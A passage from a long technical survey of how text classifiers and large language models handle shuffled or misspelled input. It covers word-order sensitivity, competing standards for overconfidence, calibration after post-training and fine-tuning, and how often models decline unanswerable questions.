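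For about 15% of the reviews, the order of the words had a large effect. A classifier that only added up word scores would show no such effect, because the sum is the same in any order. Some shuffles may suggest a different meaning, as when "not dull but thrilling" becomes "not thrilling but dull".

### Why the classifiers are not simply bags of words

A bag-of-words classifier would give every shuffled version of an example the same label as the original, so shuffling would never change whether its answer was right. None of the six networks that Sinha and colleagues tested behaved like this. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large lost some of its right answers after shuffling but also corrected some wrong ones. Among the examples it originally got wrong but got right after at least one shuffle, it labelled 38.3% of the shuffled versions correctly.

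Sinha and colleagues then looked for features that made a shuffled sentence more likely to get the correct label. One was keeping more of the original sentence's neighbouring word pairs. But the transformers still chose the correct label about 66% of the time in the group with the fewest surviving pairs, so these pairs explain only part of the result.

The other feature was whether each word stood near the kinds of words that usually surround it. The researchers labelled every word in the training data with one of 17 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and recorded which parts of speech were most common around each word. An English noun, for instance, often follows an article or an adjective. They then measured how well each shuffled sentence fitted these patterns compared with the original. The three transformers gave the correct label more often when the fit was better. The three older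 networks gave it about equally often, or less often, when the fit was better.

Transformers may therefore partly reconstruct a sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours. But both findings are only correlations, because the researchers didn't change the word pairs or the surrounding parts of speech independently of everything else. They also say their evidence for syntactic knowledge needs further verification.

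*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) provides better causal evidence. It uses a program that starts with shuffled words and repeatedly cuts and rearranges the sentence until it finds an order to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a high probability. On newspaper sentences, the orders it found were on average about as probable as the originals, though often different. Random shuffling lowered accuracy on nearly all the GLUE tasks, but reordering the words with a language model recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

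The repair changed only the order of the words, so the improvement must have come from the order. A pure bag-of-words classifier would have gained nothing, and neither would one that could already unscramble every sentence. The classifiers therefore make some use of word order but cannot always recover it from shuffled text.

### When the words reveal their own order

Some sentences are easier to unscramble than others. The words "Sam", "throws", "the" and "rock" make only one sensible sentence, because a rock can't throw Sam, but "Sam", "beats" and "John" could make either "Sam beats John" or "John beats Sam".

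Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested whether this affects how often a classifier keeps its answer. They trained a language model to restore the order of shuffled Wikipedia sentences. It restored 94.8% of simple sentences like the one about the rock, but only 50.6% of sentences like the one about Sam and John, where it could do little better than guess who beat whom. For each sentence in their main experiment, they then computed:

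recoverability = log₂(probability of the original order, given the shuffled words ÷ probability of the sentence without that information)

The value is high when the shuffled words make the original sentence much easier to guess. The researchers call this value pointwise mutual information, and they averaged it over six shuffles of each sentence.

In one experiment, RoBERTa classified shuffled versions of examples it had originally classified correctly, drawn from seven tasks. It tended to keep its answer more often when the original word order was easier to recover. The relationship was almost flat for SST-2 and MRPC, where RoBERTa kept most of its answers whether or not the order was easy to recover. It was steep for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

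The overall effect is uncertain. The estimate was 1.87, but the reported interval, −0.09 to 3.67, includes zero. The evidence is also correlational. The researchers accounted for sentence length, but sentences whose order is easy to recover may differ in other ways, such as having simpler wording.

### Traces of order in shuffled pretraining

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that a network pretrained on shuffled sentences still learns something about word order, although the results of Sinha, Jia and colleagues might suggest otherwise. The study took the same networks, left them unchanged, and trained a simple linear classifier on each network's representations of two words in a normal sentence to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the network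 pretrained on normal text, 71.8% for the one pretrained on shuffled sentences and 50.2% for the one without positions (chance is 50%).

Part of the explanation is that Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the less common ones into fragments. The fragments of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the network could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

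Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed that the fragments matter by training small networks. Networks trained on text shuffled after being split into fragments retained less information about order, but still some. That information seems to come from sentence length, because some words are more common in short sentences and others in long ones. The network learned no useful pattern of positions when the researchers drew fragments at random regardless of sentence length, but a pattern reappeared when they used different fragment frequencies for short and long sentences.

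*Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) reports that most published ways of scrambling text disturb the overall order but leave much of the local structure intact, and that accuracy is strongly correlated with how much of it survives. Shuffling words at test time is therefore less destructive to a transformer than it looks to a reader.

### Tasks that need more order

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on harder tasks than those in GLUE. In WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a classifier has to work out which person or thing a word refers to. For example, to identify "he" as Sid in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," a reader must know who explained the theory to whom, and in English that depends on word order. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension with news articles. Its scores measure overlap with the correct answer, while the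 other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Pretrained on normal text | Pretrained on shuffled sentences | No positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by about 5 to 12 points on four of these tasks, compared with an average of 3.3 on the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on normal sentences evidently couldn't make up for all that the network missed in pretraining. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time, and the drop there erased more than half of the network's advantage over guessing.

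COPA lost only 1.9 points here, although Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy found it among the tasks most sensitive to shuffling. The results don't necessarily conflict, because this experiment shuffled the pretraining text and theirs shuffled the test sentences. The normally pretrained network also scored only about 12 points above chance on COPA, so it had little accuracy to lose.

WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve through simple associations between words, and Ravishankar and colleagues think this is why word order mattered so much on those two tasks. The adversarial dataset ANLI fits this pattern. When Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence in each ANLI example, the base version of RoBERTa kept 57.7% of its correct answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa kept 79.4% of all its answers on MNLI. But 57.7% is still well above chance for three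 classes, and many answers didn't depend on word order even on a dataset designed to be difficult.

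## Is high confidence on a shuffled sentence a mistake?

Pham and colleagues' classifiers were 96% confident on average about Quora question pairs in which one question had been shuffled. Whether that is a mistake depends on how confident they should have been, and the researchers who ran the shuffling experiments disagree about that.

### Incompatible standards

Gupta and colleagues hold that a shuffled sentence has no correct label. In natural language inference, a shuffled hypothesis can't support "entailment" or "contradiction". They also rule out "neutral", because that label describes a sentence unrelated to the premise, and a shuffled hypothesis isn't a sentence. A reliable classifier would therefore pick a label at random, with a confidence of 1/K, where K is the number of labels.

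Pham and colleagues want a classifier to reject a shuffled sentence if the task offers a way to do so, and otherwise to perform at chance. They count the negative label as a rejection in every two-class task except sentiment. By this standard, "not duplicate" is the right answer for a shuffled pair on QQP, and a classifier could be 99% confident in it without making a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues start from the theory that whether one sentence entails another depends on the conditions under which each is true. A shuffled sentence has no such conditions, so the inference task is undefined for it. They describe three imaginary models that would each respond consistently. Model A treats shuffled sentences as meaningless and always answers "neutral", Model B fails to interpret them and gives every label the same probability, and Model C ignores word order and answers as it did before. The real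 networks came closest to Model C, although they also classified some examples correctly after shuffling that they had got wrong in the original order.

| Standard | Answer to a shuffled example | Confidence that fits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | No label is correct | 1/K |
| Pham and colleagues, task with a negative label | The negative label | Can be high |
| Pham and colleagues, sentiment | A guess | 1/K |
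| Model A | "Neutral" | Can be high |
| Model B | A guess | 1/K |
| Model C | The original answer | Same as before |

### The case for keeping the answer

A shuffled film review that contains "thrilling" was probably favourable before its words were shuffled, so a classifier may be right to label it "positive" with high confidence.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy's general explanation is that word order often repeats information the words already carry, as in their sentence about Sam and the rock. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) makes a similar point about many languages, but adds that speakers must still use word order consistently. Without a strict order, they could not report an unlikely event, such as a bone chewing a dog.

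This view can be turned into a number. A random shuffle is equally likely to produce any arrangement of the words, so the arrangement itself carries no information about the original order. What remains is how plausible each possible original was:

justified confidence in a label = probability of all the orders with that label ÷ probability of all the orders

No single confidence target, such as 1/K for K classes, is right for every shuffled sentence. If nearly every plausible order of a review's words is favourable, the justified confidence in "positive" is close to 1. But if the words are "Sam", "beats" and "John", and the label depends on who beat whom, the justified confidence is about 0.5.

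The most plausible word order can also be wrong. The unscrambling program in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse". Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy's model turned a question about how Donald Trump's becoming president of the US would affect India into one about how his becoming president of India would affect the US. Those two questions shouldn't count as duplicates on QQP.

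Gupta and colleagues' own results show that shuffled sentences keep some information about the label, although their definition assumes they keep none. RoBERTa was right about 94.0% of intact SST-2 reviews and changed 15.2% of its answers after shuffling, so it must still have given at least 78.8% of the shuffled reviews their original label. The same subtraction gives at least 67% on MNLI, where guessing would give 33%.

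Some of that information may have little to do with meaning. Gupta and colleagues note that in SNLI, words such as "animal" and "outdoors" tend to appear in hypotheses labeled "entailment" because of how people wrote the examples. A classifier can use this pattern to recover the dataset's label from a hypothesis that no longer means anything.

The right standard therefore depends on where the garbled text comes from. If a faulty scanner mixes up the words of genuine reviews, each review still has an author with an opinion, and the classifier's confidence should match its chance of identifying that opinion correctly. If a spammer submits random words, there is no opinion to identify, and a confidence of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, is the better target.

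### What people can recover

Human readers find shuffled sentences much harder than classifiers do. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers whether 100 shuffled sentences were comprehensible, with three workers judging each sentence. The majority verdict was "incomprehensible" for 94% of the shuffled sentences, compared with 8% of intact ones.

They then gave workers 50 examples of each of their nine kinds of alteration and asked them to reconstruct the text as best they could and choose a label. The figures below pool all nine kinds.

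| Dataset | Human accuracy, intact | Human accuracy, altered | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 77% | 35% | 33% |
| SST-2 | 83% | 49% | 50% |

The SST-2 result is a problem for the "thrilling" argument. The harsher alterations, such as replacing half the words with random ones, can't fully explain the workers' low accuracy. Only seven of the nine alterations work on a single text, and three of those only reorder the words. If workers had done as well on the reordered reviews as on intact ones, their accuracy on the other four kinds would have to be about 24%, far below guessing (assuming equal numbers of each kind). They must therefore have struggled with reordered reviews too. It is harder to know whether they couldn't work out the reviews or didn't try, since RoBERTa's results show that the words contained enough information.

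Sinha and colleagues tested two experts in natural language inference, one of them a linguist, on 200 MNLI pairs with both sentences shuffled. One expert labelled 58% correctly and the other 38%. On the half of the pairs that RoBERTa-large had originally classified correctly, the experts scored 65% and 41%.

The 200 shuffled pairs were all chosen from those RoBERTa-large labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design and the comparison with the experts is unfair. The selection may also have favoured pairs whose words suggest the right label, which would make the task easier than shuffled text in general. Still, 58% is well above chance, so an expert can recover some labels. The two experts' scores also differed by 20 points, so "what a person would do" is a poor standard unless many people take part.

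These experiments provide little basis for a human standard. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) found that models did reasonably well on most of its tasks even when the stories were scrambled. The researchers expected scrambling to hurt people more, but called that an open empirical question.

### When people repair a sentence

People readily interpret sentences with smaller errors. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports that several groups, including Gibson and colleagues (2013), found that readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

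The usual explanation is that readers treat a sentence as a possibly damaged message and infer what the writer meant. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* states the rule:

probability of an intended sentence, given what was read ∝ probability that it would be read that way × prior probability of the intended sentence

Suppose a sentence literally says that someone gave a daughter to a candle. If giving a candle to a daughter is 1,000 times as plausible, and writers make this kind of slip once in 50 sentences, the odds that the writer meant the candle went to the daughter are 1,000 × 1/50, or 20 to 1. A reader could then be about 95% confident in an interpretation that the grammar rules out, so high confidence in a disordered sentence is not irrational in itself.

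Researchers disagree about where these readings come from. Some think readers make the error when they work out the sentence's meaning from its form. Others think readers understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the experimenter's question.

In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) measured brain activity while 47 people read 12-word sentences, one word at a time. The researchers scrambled the sentences by swapping neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. The brain's language areas responded as strongly to these sentences as to intact ones. The response dropped to the level seen for a list of unrelated words only when the researchers moved related words as far apart as possible.

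Pham and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a similarity between people and classifiers, but brain activity isn't an answer to a classification task. The activity suggests that people keep trying to combine nearby words, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Other participants rated scrambled sentences as less natural, with fitted ratings on a seven-point scale falling from about 6.3 for intact sentences to 2.0 after seven swaps. People also became less accurate at restoring the original order with each increase in scrambling.

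The scrambling was also mild. Seven swaps moved an average of 4.3 of the 12 words, whereas Gupta and colleagues reshuffled until no two originally adjacent words were still together, which is closer to the condition in which the brain response collapsed. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* reports that readers can rebuild the grammar of locally scrambled sentences as they read, but not of severely scrambled ones, and concludes that the brain response depends on grammar after all.

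People's tolerance of word-order errors helps justify a classifier's high confidence after a few swaps, but much less so after a complete shuffle.

### How much the standard changes the error

In Pham and colleagues' averages, the amount of overconfidence depends on whether a shuffled example keeps its original label. If it does, overconfidence is confidence minus agreement (the percentage of predictions that shuffling left unchanged), because the classifiers had labelled every example correctly before shuffling. That is 80 − 75.69, or about 4 points, on RTE and 96 − 83.19, or about 13, on QQP. If no label applies, overconfidence is confidence minus 50, the chance level for two labels, which gives 30 points on RTE and 46 on QQP.

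If we instead compare the classifiers' confidence with how often they chose the negative label, they were at least 29 points overconfident on QQP. Half of the examples were "not duplicate" to begin with, and shuffling changed 16.81% of the answers. Even if every change was from "duplicate" to "not duplicate", the classifiers gave the negative label to at most 67% of the shuffled pairs.

| Dataset | Confidence, shuffled | Overconfidence if the original label stands | If the negative label is right | If no label applies |
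| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 80% | 4 points | at least 6 | 30 |
| MRPC | 89% | 5 | at least 23 | 39 |
| QNLI | 96% | 7 | at least 35 | 46 |
| SST-2 | 96% | 12 | not applicable | 46 |
| QQP | 96% | 13 | at least 29 | 46 |

Every figure is positive, so the classifiers were overconfident on average whichever standard is used. But whether the problem on RTE is minor or serious depends on the standard, and so does which classifiers look worst. The QNLI classifier seems fairly well calibrated if the original labels still apply, mainly because it rarely changes its answers, but this makes it look worse if it should have rejected shuffled questions.

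The smallest figures are also too favourable, because Pham and colleagues used only examples that the classifiers had got right. This selection made accuracy on the intact RTE examples 100%, while confidence was 81%, so the classifiers looked 19 points underconfident before shuffling. They wouldn't look that underconfident on ordinary data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the full RTE development set was 72%.

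A rough correction is possible because, in a two-class task, a wrong answer becomes right if it changes. Suppose all three models had RoBERTa's accuracy, and shuffling changed their wrong answers as often as their right ones. About 61% of shuffled RTE examples and about 77% of shuffled QQP examples would then get the original label. If confidence stayed the same, overconfidence would be about 19 points on both datasets, instead of 4 and 13. The true figures are probably lower, since classifiers tend to be less confident in their errors and wrong answers may change more easily. But RTE's apparent advantage could come largely from the selection.

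### Designing a fair test

An experimenter should decide what counts as a mistake before measuring anything, and base that decision on a use, such as recovering the opinions in badly scanned reviews. People then need to check, for each kind of alteration, whether the original label still applies. They should be able to answer "no label applies". The same people should judge both the label and whether the sentence is comprehensible, because an incomprehensible sentence can still show whether its author liked the film.

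Some alterations change the correct label, which makes mistakes easier to identify. On the grammar task CoLA, shuffling usually makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable. In other tasks, swapping two nouns can also change the correct label. For example, RoBERTa was 99% confident that a passage about Phillips managing Apollo answered the question of how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions. This is a mistake under any of the standards, whether or not meaningless sentences have correct labels.

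A classifier's confidence on shuffled sentences means little unless we also know how often it still predicts the original label. Suppose two classifiers are both 95% confident on shuffled versions of reviews they originally classified correctly. If one still classifies 95% of them correctly and the other 50%, only the first one's confidence matches how often it recovers the original labels.

The test should include examples that the classifier originally got wrong, but it must then also report accuracy, because an error that survives shuffling counts as agreement. Gupta and colleagues included such examples. On QQP, their RoBERTa had an accuracy of 90.7% before shuffling and an agreement of 88.4%, so its accuracy on shuffled pairs could have been anywhere from 79% to 98%. Its confidence was 98.8%, so it could have been overconfident by anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

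The figure to compare with confidence is accuracy averaged over shuffles, like the averages that Pham and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues report. One shuffle per sentence isn't enough, and picking the best of many is worse. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions for 98.7% of MNLI examples, but their other results imply that it was correct on only about 67% of all the shuffled versions.

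### When people disagree about the label

People will often disagree about whether a label still applies to a shuffled sentence, and researchers then have to decide what to compare the classifier's confidence with, as they do when people disagree about intact sentences. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority label is theoretically unsound when people disagree, and proposes comparing the classifier with the human judgements on each item.

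Suppose 50% of people choose "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 20% "contradiction" on every item in a test. One classifier gives these labels 95%, 3% and 2%, and another gives them 60%, 25% and 15%. Both always pick the majority label, so their accuracy is 100%. Measured against that label, the first has an expected calibration error of 5 points and the second 40, even though the second's probabilities are much closer to how people's answers are split.

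The Brier score can measure this. It adds up the squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the human shares, so a lower score is better. Here it is 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.015 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

Dogah found such a reversal in real classifiers on ambiguous inference items. For the items from SNLI, the table compares a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the spread of human judgements. Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured against the majority label, and the Brier score against the share of people who chose each label.

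| Model | ECE, fitted to single labels | ECE, fitted to human shares | Brier, fitted to single labels | Brier, fitted to human shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 9.1 | 13.0 | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base | 10.8 | 9.9 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large | 15.5 | 6.0 | 0.318 | 0.265 |

For DistilBERT, the temperature fitted to human judgements does worse when measured against the majority labels but better when measured against human opinion, so an engineer who checked only the majority labels would discard it. The two measures agree for the larger models. The choice of labels made little difference on photographs, where people rarely disagree. The average difference in Brier score between the two temperatures was 0.003 for photographs, compared with 0.079 for text.

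The size of these differences is uncertain. Dogah fitted the human-based temperature on half of the ambiguous items but the ordinary temperature on separate held-out data, so part of the improvement may come from fitting and testing on the same kind of item. On the items drawn from MNLI, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, and Dogah treats the comparison between model sizes on those items as inconclusive.

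All of these items were intact sentences. Applying the method to shuffled ones would take many more judgements per item than Gupta and colleagues' three or Sinha and colleagues' two. If people were split 60 to 40 between two labels, three randomly chosen judges would still all agree 28% of the time.

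## Do large language models used as classifiers behave differently?

Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, can classify text without training on the task. A user describes the labels in a prompt, and the model writes its answer. Engineers can also fine-tune an LLM on labelled examples, as they do with BERT. Much like BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned LLMs are barely less confident on questions they handle badly. The calibration of prompted models depends heavily on how the developer trained the model after pretraining and on how the user obtains the confidence.

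### Three ways to obtain a confidence

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the prompt lists the possible answers as (A), (B) and (C), a user can take the probability of each letter, rescale the three to add up to one, and use the largest as the model's confidence.

Rescaling discards the probability of every other reply, including objections, which an LLM can express but BERT has no output for. Suppose the prompt contains a garbled sentence, and the model gives 4% to "A", 1% to "B" and 95% to words that would begin an objection, such as "This sentence makes no sense". After rescaling, "A" has a confidence of 80%.

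A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when the company hides the token probabilities. The model generates this percentage as text, so it may not match those probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the ratings in its experiments were mostly high. A model that usually writes "90%" may well write it after a garbled sentence too.

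The third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers are "positive", the confidence is 80%. This method gives a wrong answer high confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that always restores the shuffled words of "The mouse chases the cat" to "The cat chases the mouse" will give the same wrong answer all ten times, for a confidence of 100%.

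Some products report a rescaled figure instead, like one of the models that Brom audited. These products are decision models, LLMs adapted to return a probability for each of the user's options without writing any text. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five of them and found that four calculate their "confidence" from the entropy of the probabilities:

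reported confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ ln(number of options)

In one example, a model gave 89.6% to the most urgent of three categories for a hospital patient but reported a confidence of 0.632. Either number may differ from the chance that the answer is right.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained LLMs with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the options were listed with letters, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, even on questions designed to mislead. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. Listing the options mattered because a model otherwise divides its probability among different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

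After pretraining, developers usually train an LLM further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model appeared badly calibrated, which they attribute to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on whatever receives the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

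OpenAI saw the same change in GPT-4. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) still found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. Among answers given a probability of about 0.96, 93% of GPT-4's were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's.

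More recent studies attribute poor calibration to particular kinds of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model to widen the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so it doesn't reward the model for assigning probabilities that match how often its answers are right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

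*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured large calibration errors, with an ECE of 21.2 points for GPT-4o and 25.2 points on medical questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO. Using a pretrained model as a reference for the right level of confidence reduced these to 7.0 and 5.4 points. Like the temperature of 2.5, this corrected much of the error, at least on intact questions.

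Written reasoning can also harm calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence by how often sampled answers have the same meaning, and argues that this measure is calibrated only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write. That condition can fail when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning the model has not yet written.

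*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current commercial models are still overconfident on average. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy most on hard tasks, and they were underconfident on the easiest ones. This would happen if confidence changes less than accuracy as tasks get harder. Distorting an input also makes a task harder, so the same pattern would leave the models overconfident on distorted text.

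### LLMs fine-tuned as classifiers

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, to choose the letter of the right answer to a question. They trained it on ARC-E (easy school science questions) and tested it on SciQ (more science questions), ARC-C (harder school science questions) and CSQA (questions about everyday situations).

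The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy plus ECE again gives the upper limit on average confidence.

| Tested on | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Upper limit on mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (familiar) | 92.8% | 6.54 | 99% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.72 | 99% |
| ARC-C | 79.8% | 18.25 | 98% |
| CSQA | 72.1% | 25.42 | 97% |

Accuracy fell by 21 points between ARC-E and CSQA, but average confidence fell by only about 2, assuming nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. RoBERTa's confidence fell by more when Desai and Durrett moved it from SWAG to HellaSWAG, so a much larger model does not necessarily respond better to unfamiliar questions.

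The change of dataset explains little of the calibration error on ARC-C. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on ARC-C itself, its ECE was still 17.24 points. The model was almost certain of nearly every answer, and more of its answers were wrong because the questions were hard. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison for CSQA, whose questions also have five options instead of the usual four.

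A stronger model has a lower ECE but isn't necessarily less certain. After ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-C, the newer Qwen3-8B-Base had an ECE of 8.10 points on that dataset, less than half of Llama's. But it was right 91.5% of the time, so its average confidence could still have been above 99%.

Most of the overconfidence develops late in fine-tuning, as it did with RoBERTa. On SciQ, Llama's accuracy rose from 93.0% early in fine-tuning to 93.4% later, while its ECE rose from 2.82 points to 6.33. Xie and colleagues' method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration (EUA-Cal), therefore keeps a copy of the model from the start of fine-tuning, or from 5 to 15 updates later, and uses it to restrain the final model.

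One part of EUA-Cal adds a penalty to the loss when the current probabilities move away from the early copy's. With this penalty alone, the loss on a training example is lowest when:

probability of the right answer = (1 + α × early probability) ÷ (1 + α)

Here α is the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2 and the early copy gave the right answer a probability of 50%, the best value is 92%. If the early copy gave it 95%, the best value is 99%. Label smoothing uses the same target for every example, whereas EUA-Cal allows more confidence on questions that were easy from the start. A second penalty works similarly, but its probabilities depend on how closely the early copy's representation of a question resembles its average representation for each answer.

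EUA-Cal roughly halved the error on the harder test sets:

| Tested on | ECE, ordinary | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (familiar) | 6.54 | 1.67 | 92.7% |
| SciQ | 6.72 | 2.50 | 92.2% |
| ARC-C | 18.25 | 9.25 | 77.6% |
| CSQA | 25.42 | 12.48 | 73.1% |

The model's confidence also varied more with difficulty. By the same calculation as before, it fell by about 9 points between ARC-E and CSQA instead of 2. But the model was still overconfident, and its accuracy on ARC-C was about 2 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

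Decision models, which companies adapt to many tasks at once, were better calibrated on one difficult test. Delaunay used 300 examples from HANS, the inference problems on which a RoBERTa trained on MNLI had been 95% confident and 54% right. Four decision models with at least 4 billion parameters had ECEs between 3.0 and 8.7 points, and the difference from RoBERTa's 41-point gap is far too large to be chance. However, HANS has been public since 2019, so their training data may have included it, and the sample is too small to rank the four reliably.

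A model fine-tuned on clean text can also lose its advantage when the text contains typing errors. Brom compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with Laya, a model fine-tuned on the task's clean labels. Laya was 2.3 points more accurate on clean Portuguese text and 1.2 points more accurate on clean English. With typing errors and other noise added, Laya's accuracy ranged from half a point above Jev's to 2.7 points below it.

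### Prompted models on text with typing errors

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured how typing errors affect the token probabilities of six LLMs. They took French questions from seven kinds of task and either left out apostrophes, left out accents, or replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys. The table compares the original text with the heavier level of editing, which altered about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two changes.

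| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | ECE, original | ECE, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 16.4 | 16.6 |

Editing the text changed each model's expected calibration error (ECE) by less than one point, but ECE differed by up to 20 points between models. Gemma-3-27B's ECE was 10 points higher than Qwen3-14B's, although the two were about equally accurate on the original text. A user worried about calibration would gain more from comparing models than from correcting typing errors.

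The edits were mild, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so there was little reason for confidence to change. This may also be why temperatures fitted on the original text worked well on the edited text, unlike those that Lehmann and colleagues fitted on clear satellite images and applied to cloudy ones.

Heavier damage to the text can make confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in an answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC for using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones was 66.6% with clean text and 63.3% with real human typing errors. Swapping characters, which damaged the numbers as well as the words, lowered it to 57.5%, and only 37% of the answers were right. LLaDA works differently from most LLMs, so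 these figures may not apply to them.

How a user obtains the confidence also matters. On HANS, Delaunay found an ECE of 14.4 points for Gemma4-8B when its confidence came from the probability of a single answer token, but 37.8 points when the model wrote out a structured answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined the confidence percentages a model states after someone changes a few words to mislead it. In some tests, the edits changed some of the answers but lowered average stated confidence only slightly.

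### Questions that have no answer

An LLM can reply that a question has no answer. Whether it uses this ability is another matter.

Offering a language model "none of the above" as an answer doesn't ensure that the model will choose it when it should. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their models became less accurate and worse calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

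Newer models still often answer when they shouldn't. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gave 20 LLMs questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models fine-tuned to reason at length were 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, which made up much of their training. A carefully written instruction in the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

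*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often answer unsolvable problems anyway. A confidence score computed only from the answer can miss this internal information.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorted a model's responses into right answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The model's confidence score was higher for right answers than for the other two groups, but it hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A user who rejects answers below a confidence threshold can therefore catch some of both, but can't tell which is which. The difference matters because a better model might correct a wrong answer, whereas an unanswerable question has to go back to the person who asked it.

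Training a model to predict whether it will be right might help, but this prediction can also become unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before it wrote anything, the probability that it would answer a question correctly. On trivia questions like those in its training, the estimate separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 86.4%. On an unfamiliar task, which asks for the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 60.6%.

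These questions were all readable English. A model could recognise a false premise without recognising that a sentence's words are in random order, or the reverse.

### Can LLMs restore scrambled text?

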